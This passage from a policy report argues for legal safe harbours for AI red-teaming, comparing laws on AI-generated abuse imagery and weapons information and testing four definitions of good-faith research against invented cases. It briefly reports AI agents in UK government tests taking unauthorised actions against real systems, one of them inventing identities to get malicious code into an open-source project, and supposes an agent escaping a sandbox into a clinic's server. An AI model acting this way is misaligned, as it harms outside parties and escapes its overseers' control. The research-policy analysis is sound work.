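US law is more complicated because of the First Amendment. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children. Congress then passed a narrower law, section 1466A, which covers such images if they are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* reports that prosecutors have used this law against a man accused of generating obscene images of fictional children with the image model Stable Diffusion.

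Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, concluded that the US Constitution protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material but not all of it. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a summary of that work, gives faked pornographic images of teenage girls as an example of unprotected material. British law is stricter, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explores what the difference means for investigators. The American exception is of little use to a tester, who can't know before generating an image whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child.

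No federal law protects this testing. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possession, but that does not prevent a federal prosecution. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. For now it has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to hold the material, which slows its work.

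Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute, as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw it. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would take too long to negotiate.

Pfefferkorn suggests keeping out impostors by limiting immunity to people whom a company employs or has under contract. That would be simple to check and would let developers fix their models sooner, but it would exclude every independent researcher. The British approach is better in this respect because a public official decides who may test. Congress could copy it by letting a government body authorise a few independent teams alongside the companies' own.

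In January 2026, after Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, Pfefferkorn argued in the New York Times for immediate hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Resistance to a safe harbour is partly political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see legal protection for testing as a favour to large technology companies.

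Several related bills have appeared, but their main provisions concern other problems:

- A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim deals with abuse images in the data that developers use to train models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*, it would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith.
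- The US Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement.
- AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill to stop federal agencies using certain AI models. It shares a short name with the House draft on liability but is a separate proposal.

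The storage bill is still a useful precedent. To qualify, a company must have a contract with a law enforcement or prosecuting agency and meet specific security requirements, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. Congress could set similar conditions for testers.

### Information about weapons

Laws on weapons information usually give researchers more freedom, because they often depend on how a person intends to use the information. In the United States, it is a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner plans to use it for one. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make these weapons does not have that intention.

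Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. Since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as possible reasonable excuses. A hobbyist could still argue that testing was reasonable, but would be less certain of the defence than a university lab.

These laws cover only part of the danger, because a researcher can lawfully obtain a dangerous answer and then leave it in an unsecured folder. A safe harbour should therefore require testers to store such answers securely. A safe harbour also cannot override secrecy laws or export controls, so a team that expects to produce restricted technical information should get government permission before it starts.

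## How the competing definitions decide the same cases

Every tester has to obey secrecy laws and bans on illegal images, however good-faith research is defined. For most other testing, the definition matters a great deal, because two sensible definitions can lead to opposite decisions about the same person. The eight cases in this comparison are invented.

### The four tests

*The extended charging policy* is the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, widened to cover harmful AI behaviour. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked for this change to protect people who test for bias, toxic content and misinformation. Testers need no approval to start, but the policy only sets out when federal prosecutors should decline a case.

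*The published rules* are the commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024. If the developer has adopted them and put its main product in scope, anyone who follows the rules may start research, and the developer gives up its own legal claims and makes reasonable efforts to keep their account open.

*The developer's permission* means the company grants exceptions case by case, on terms like those of HackerOne's standard promise. It gives up its legal claims against the people it admits but promises nothing about their accounts.

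*Vetting* borrows its definition of a "qualified researcher" from the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a 2022 U.S. Senate bill that lapsed, and assumes that Congress has extended it from social media data to AI systems. Researchers must belong to a US university or nonprofit, and their project must be noncommercial, serve the public interest and clear any ethics review it needs. The National Science Foundation judges the project's scientific merit, and the FTC checks it for privacy and security risks. The company may cut off an approved researcher only if it reasonably believes they are breaking the project's safeguards. The clauses in the bill's section on researchers impose only duties, although the section's heading includes the word "immunity". Even so, a developer would struggle to sue someone for using access that the law had required it to give.

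### The results

Each cell in the table shows, in order, whether the person may begin under the test's protection, whether the test protects the account from closure, and who gives up the right to sue or prosecute. "Nobody" means the ordinary law applies, and the person may still have done nothing illegal.

| Case | Extended charging policy | Published rules | Developer's permission | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
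| A student tests a chatbot for bias | Yes / no / federal prosecutors | Yes / yes / developer | If allowed / no / developer | If approved / yes / developer, in practice |
| An artist without an institution looks for copied images | Doubtful / no / perhaps federal prosecutors | Yes / doubtful / developer | If allowed / no / developer | No / no / nobody |
| A newspaper gathers evidence for its own lawsuit | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody | Unlikely / no / nobody | No / no / nobody |
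| A paid contractor finds a flaw that its client, the developer, wants kept quiet | Yes / no / federal prosecutors | Yes / no / perhaps developer | Yes / no / developer, for the testing only | Yes, under its contract / no / nobody |
| A rival benchmarks a model and keeps the outputs for training | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody | Unlikely / no / nobody | No / no / nobody |
| An anonymous user posts a working jailbreak at once | Yes / no / perhaps federal prosecutors | Yes, until the post / no / nobody | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody |
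| A tester demands payment before reporting | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody | No / no / nobody |
| An academic's agent enters a stranger's server | Yes / no / federal prosecutors | Yes / yes / developer, but not the server's owner | If allowed / no / developer, but not the owner | If approved / yes, unless careless / developer in practice, but not the owner |

Under a narrower hacking law, the student, the artist, the newspaper and the rival would not risk prosecution for hacking, because all four use a service that is open to them. Federal prosecutors already accept much of this. The hacking chapter of the Department of Justice's manual, *9-48.000*, requires them to be ready to prove that a person knowingly entered an area that was off limits, not just that the person later misused information they were allowed to obtain. So the rival has probably not committed a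 hacking offence, despite failing all four tests. If legislators also made contract terms against safety testing unenforceable, the student would have little to fear except losing the account.

### Students, artists and newspapers

All four tests can protect the student, but the protection would start at very different times. If an American vetting body took 80 working days, the limit for European regulators under the Digital Services Act, the student would wait about four months and the course might be over. The charging policy helps only because of the extension, since the policy's current wording does not cover bias.

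The artist may not meet the charging policy's requirement to use the findings primarily for "security or safety", because an image generator that reproduces film stills threatens artists' incomes, which is hard to describe as a safety problem. The published rules cover any output that the developer's usage policy prohibits, and such policies commonly prohibit copyright infringement. But the developer may still close the artist's account, because it checks for affiliation with a recognised institution. Vetting excludes the artist outright for the same reason.

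If a developer refuses permission, the artist may never learn why. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from Disclose.io, reports that in September OpenAI and Google restricted their most advanced hacking tools to users they had vetted, and that neither had published its criteria. Unpublished criteria are a poor way to choose testers, because honest applicants can't fix a problem they haven't been told about.

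The newspaper does not qualify because it plans to use the answers in a lawsuit. The Knight Institute's draft bill for social media, on which the published rules partly rest, protects information only if the person uses it to inform the public. A reporter could send a hundred prompts and publish the answers, but the newspaper would lose that protection if its lawyers put the same answers in a complaint. Some developers go further and cut off access. Longpre and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama 2, for example, ends a user's access if the model's outputs become part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

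A research exemption can reasonably exclude litigation, since a lawsuit serves the person who brings it. But a newspaper needs some evidence before it can sue, and a court can order the developer to hand over its records only once the suit has begun. A separate rule could stop companies from punishing people who collect evidence through ordinary use of a product.

### Contractors and rivals

The contractor has permission to test, so only disclosure is in dispute. Under the published rules, the developer promises not to bring "any legal action" against a researcher who complies, which could cover a contractor who reports the flaw and waits 90 days. But the clause that waives contract terms mentions only the public terms of use and usage policies. The client would argue that the contractor's confidentiality agreement still applies, and would probably win.

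In July several governments jointly advised software makers to drop confidentiality terms that permanently bar researchers from disclosing a flaw, according to *Policy Pulse*, but the advice isn't binding. Whistleblower law may not help either, because it usually protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous model may not break any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a small testing firm can't count on getting that coverage. A safe harbour could leave ordinary trade secrets confidential but cancel any term that stops a contractor from telling a regulator about a dangerous flaw.

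The tests give the same result for the rival's original plan, but they would differ if it deleted the outputs and used only the scores to fix the same weakness in its own chatbot. The charging policy and the published rules could then both protect it. Vetting would still exclude it as a commercial user, and the developer could refuse for any reason.

### The instant jailbreak and the runaway agent

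The Justice Department's definition sets no waiting period before publication. Its care clause concerns how a person tests, so someone could test harmlessly, post the jailbreak an hour later and argue that publicity makes users safer. The published rules close this gap with an embargo, usually of 90 days. Publication can also lead to legal claims that none of the definitions addresses. *Policy Pulse* reports that in July a federal judge ordered published research on an iPhone exploit to be deleted on trade-secret grounds.

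Suppose a professor builds a copy of a clinic's website to test an AI agent and checks that the machine is offline, but an unnoticed connection lets the agent into the real clinic's server. The charging policy favours the professor because its test is whether the work was designed to avoid harm. Prosecutors must also show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

A judge hearing a lawsuit is not bound by that policy. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that older cases support liability for runaway agents under the CFAA, although no court has applied the Act to a frontier model. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended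 damage. Neither case fits the professor well, because both defendants released software meant to reach other people's machines, while the professor tried to contain the agent.

A newer ruling makes the professor a more likely defendant than the developer. On 4 August a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's servers through the AI agent in Perplexity's browser. According to *Policy Pulse*, the court treated the agent as a tool and the user who directed it as the one who gained access. The court did not have to decide how this applies when an agent goes somewhere its user didn't send it.

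The clinic can sue under all four tests because it has promised nothing. Vetting could even leave the professor worse off, because under the 2022 bill a researcher who negligently breaks a project's safeguards may face civil and criminal enforcement.

### Eight choices for a legislator

The wordings below are illustrations, not text from any bill.

| Choice | One wording | Favours | Another wording | Favours |
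|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered flaws | A weakness that lets someone read, alter or block data without permission | Developers, and traditional security researchers | Any behaviour of an AI system that could harm people or that its developer prohibits | People who study bias, copying or bad advice |
| Eligible persons | A person named in a project that the agency has approved | Universities and large nonprofits | Any person who meets the conditions of this section | Artists, reporters and hobbyists |
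| Purpose | The person tests solely to find or correct a flaw | Developers | The tests are reasonably designed to find or measure a flaw, whatever else the person hopes to gain | Professionals, and people with a personal stake |
| Care | The testing causes no harm | Outsiders whose systems a test might reach | The person takes the precautions a reasonable tester would take | Careful testers who have bad luck |
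| Disclosure | The person publishes only with the developer's written consent | Developers | The person reports promptly and may publish after 90 days, or sooner if users need a warning that would not help attackers | Researchers and the public |
| Judge of good faith | The developer decides, acting reasonably | Developers | An independent arbitrator decides, and either side may appeal to a court | Critics of the developer |
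| Burden of proof | The person must prove that they met every condition | Developers with large legal budgets | If the person produces a dated plan, logs and a report, the claimant must prove a breach | Testers without lawyers |
| Remedy for retaliation | The developer must reopen an account that it closed wrongly | Developers, because retaliation costs them little | The developer must reopen the account within ten days and pay the person's losses and legal costs | Testers who depend on one product |

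These choices affect one another. A law that covers "any person" does not protect the artist if it also says "solely" and the artist plans to sue. Such a law gives a critic very little protection if the developer decides what counts as good faith.

The care clause needs the most thought. In July Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft law that would protect security researchers only if their work did not overburden or endanger the system. According to the official explanation, any doubt should count against the researcher. The bulletin *Policy Pulse* objects that the draft ignores intent, so a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed. It proposes adding an intent requirement and turning the conditions about effects into a presumption that either side could rebut.

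Judging by results can also excuse bad testing. The same bulletin describes July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed and caused no known harm, so a simple no-harm rule would have treated those tests as safe.

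Legislators should also say whose harm counts. IBM (2025) copies the Justice Department's definition into its own policy but requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public. If harm to IBM includes harm to its reputation, an accurate report of an embarrassing flaw could break the rule. A law could avoid this problem by defining harm as physical injury, financial loss to outsiders, exposed private data and damaged systems.

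Even when the decision-maker is independent, there should be a way to appeal. Under the 2022 bill, nobody could challenge in court whether the two agencies were right to approve or reject a project. That would keep developers from delaying an approved study with a lawsuit, but it would also keep researchers from contesting a wrongful refusal in court.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the student's laptop fails and the remaining records leave a judge exactly undecided about whether the student followed the rules. The student would lose under the first wording and the developer under the second. Legislators who prefer the stricter approach could model it on an antitrust amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, which would require an organisation claiming the exemption to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and "exclusively"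 for a permitted purpose. That is reasonable to ask of a company with a legal department, but it is a heavy burden for a student.

Retaliation is hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of raising child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns, and outsiders can't easily check. A developer that closes a tester's account can likewise say it did so because of suspicious traffic. A law could treat closing an account within 90 days of a critical report as retaliation unless the developer shows another reason.

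The 2022 bill would usefully require a company that cut off an approved researcher to tell the FTC in writing, and the FTC would promptly review the decision. Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation would be trivial for a leading developer, so the review would matter more. A company could still act immediately to protect someone's life or respond to malicious activity.
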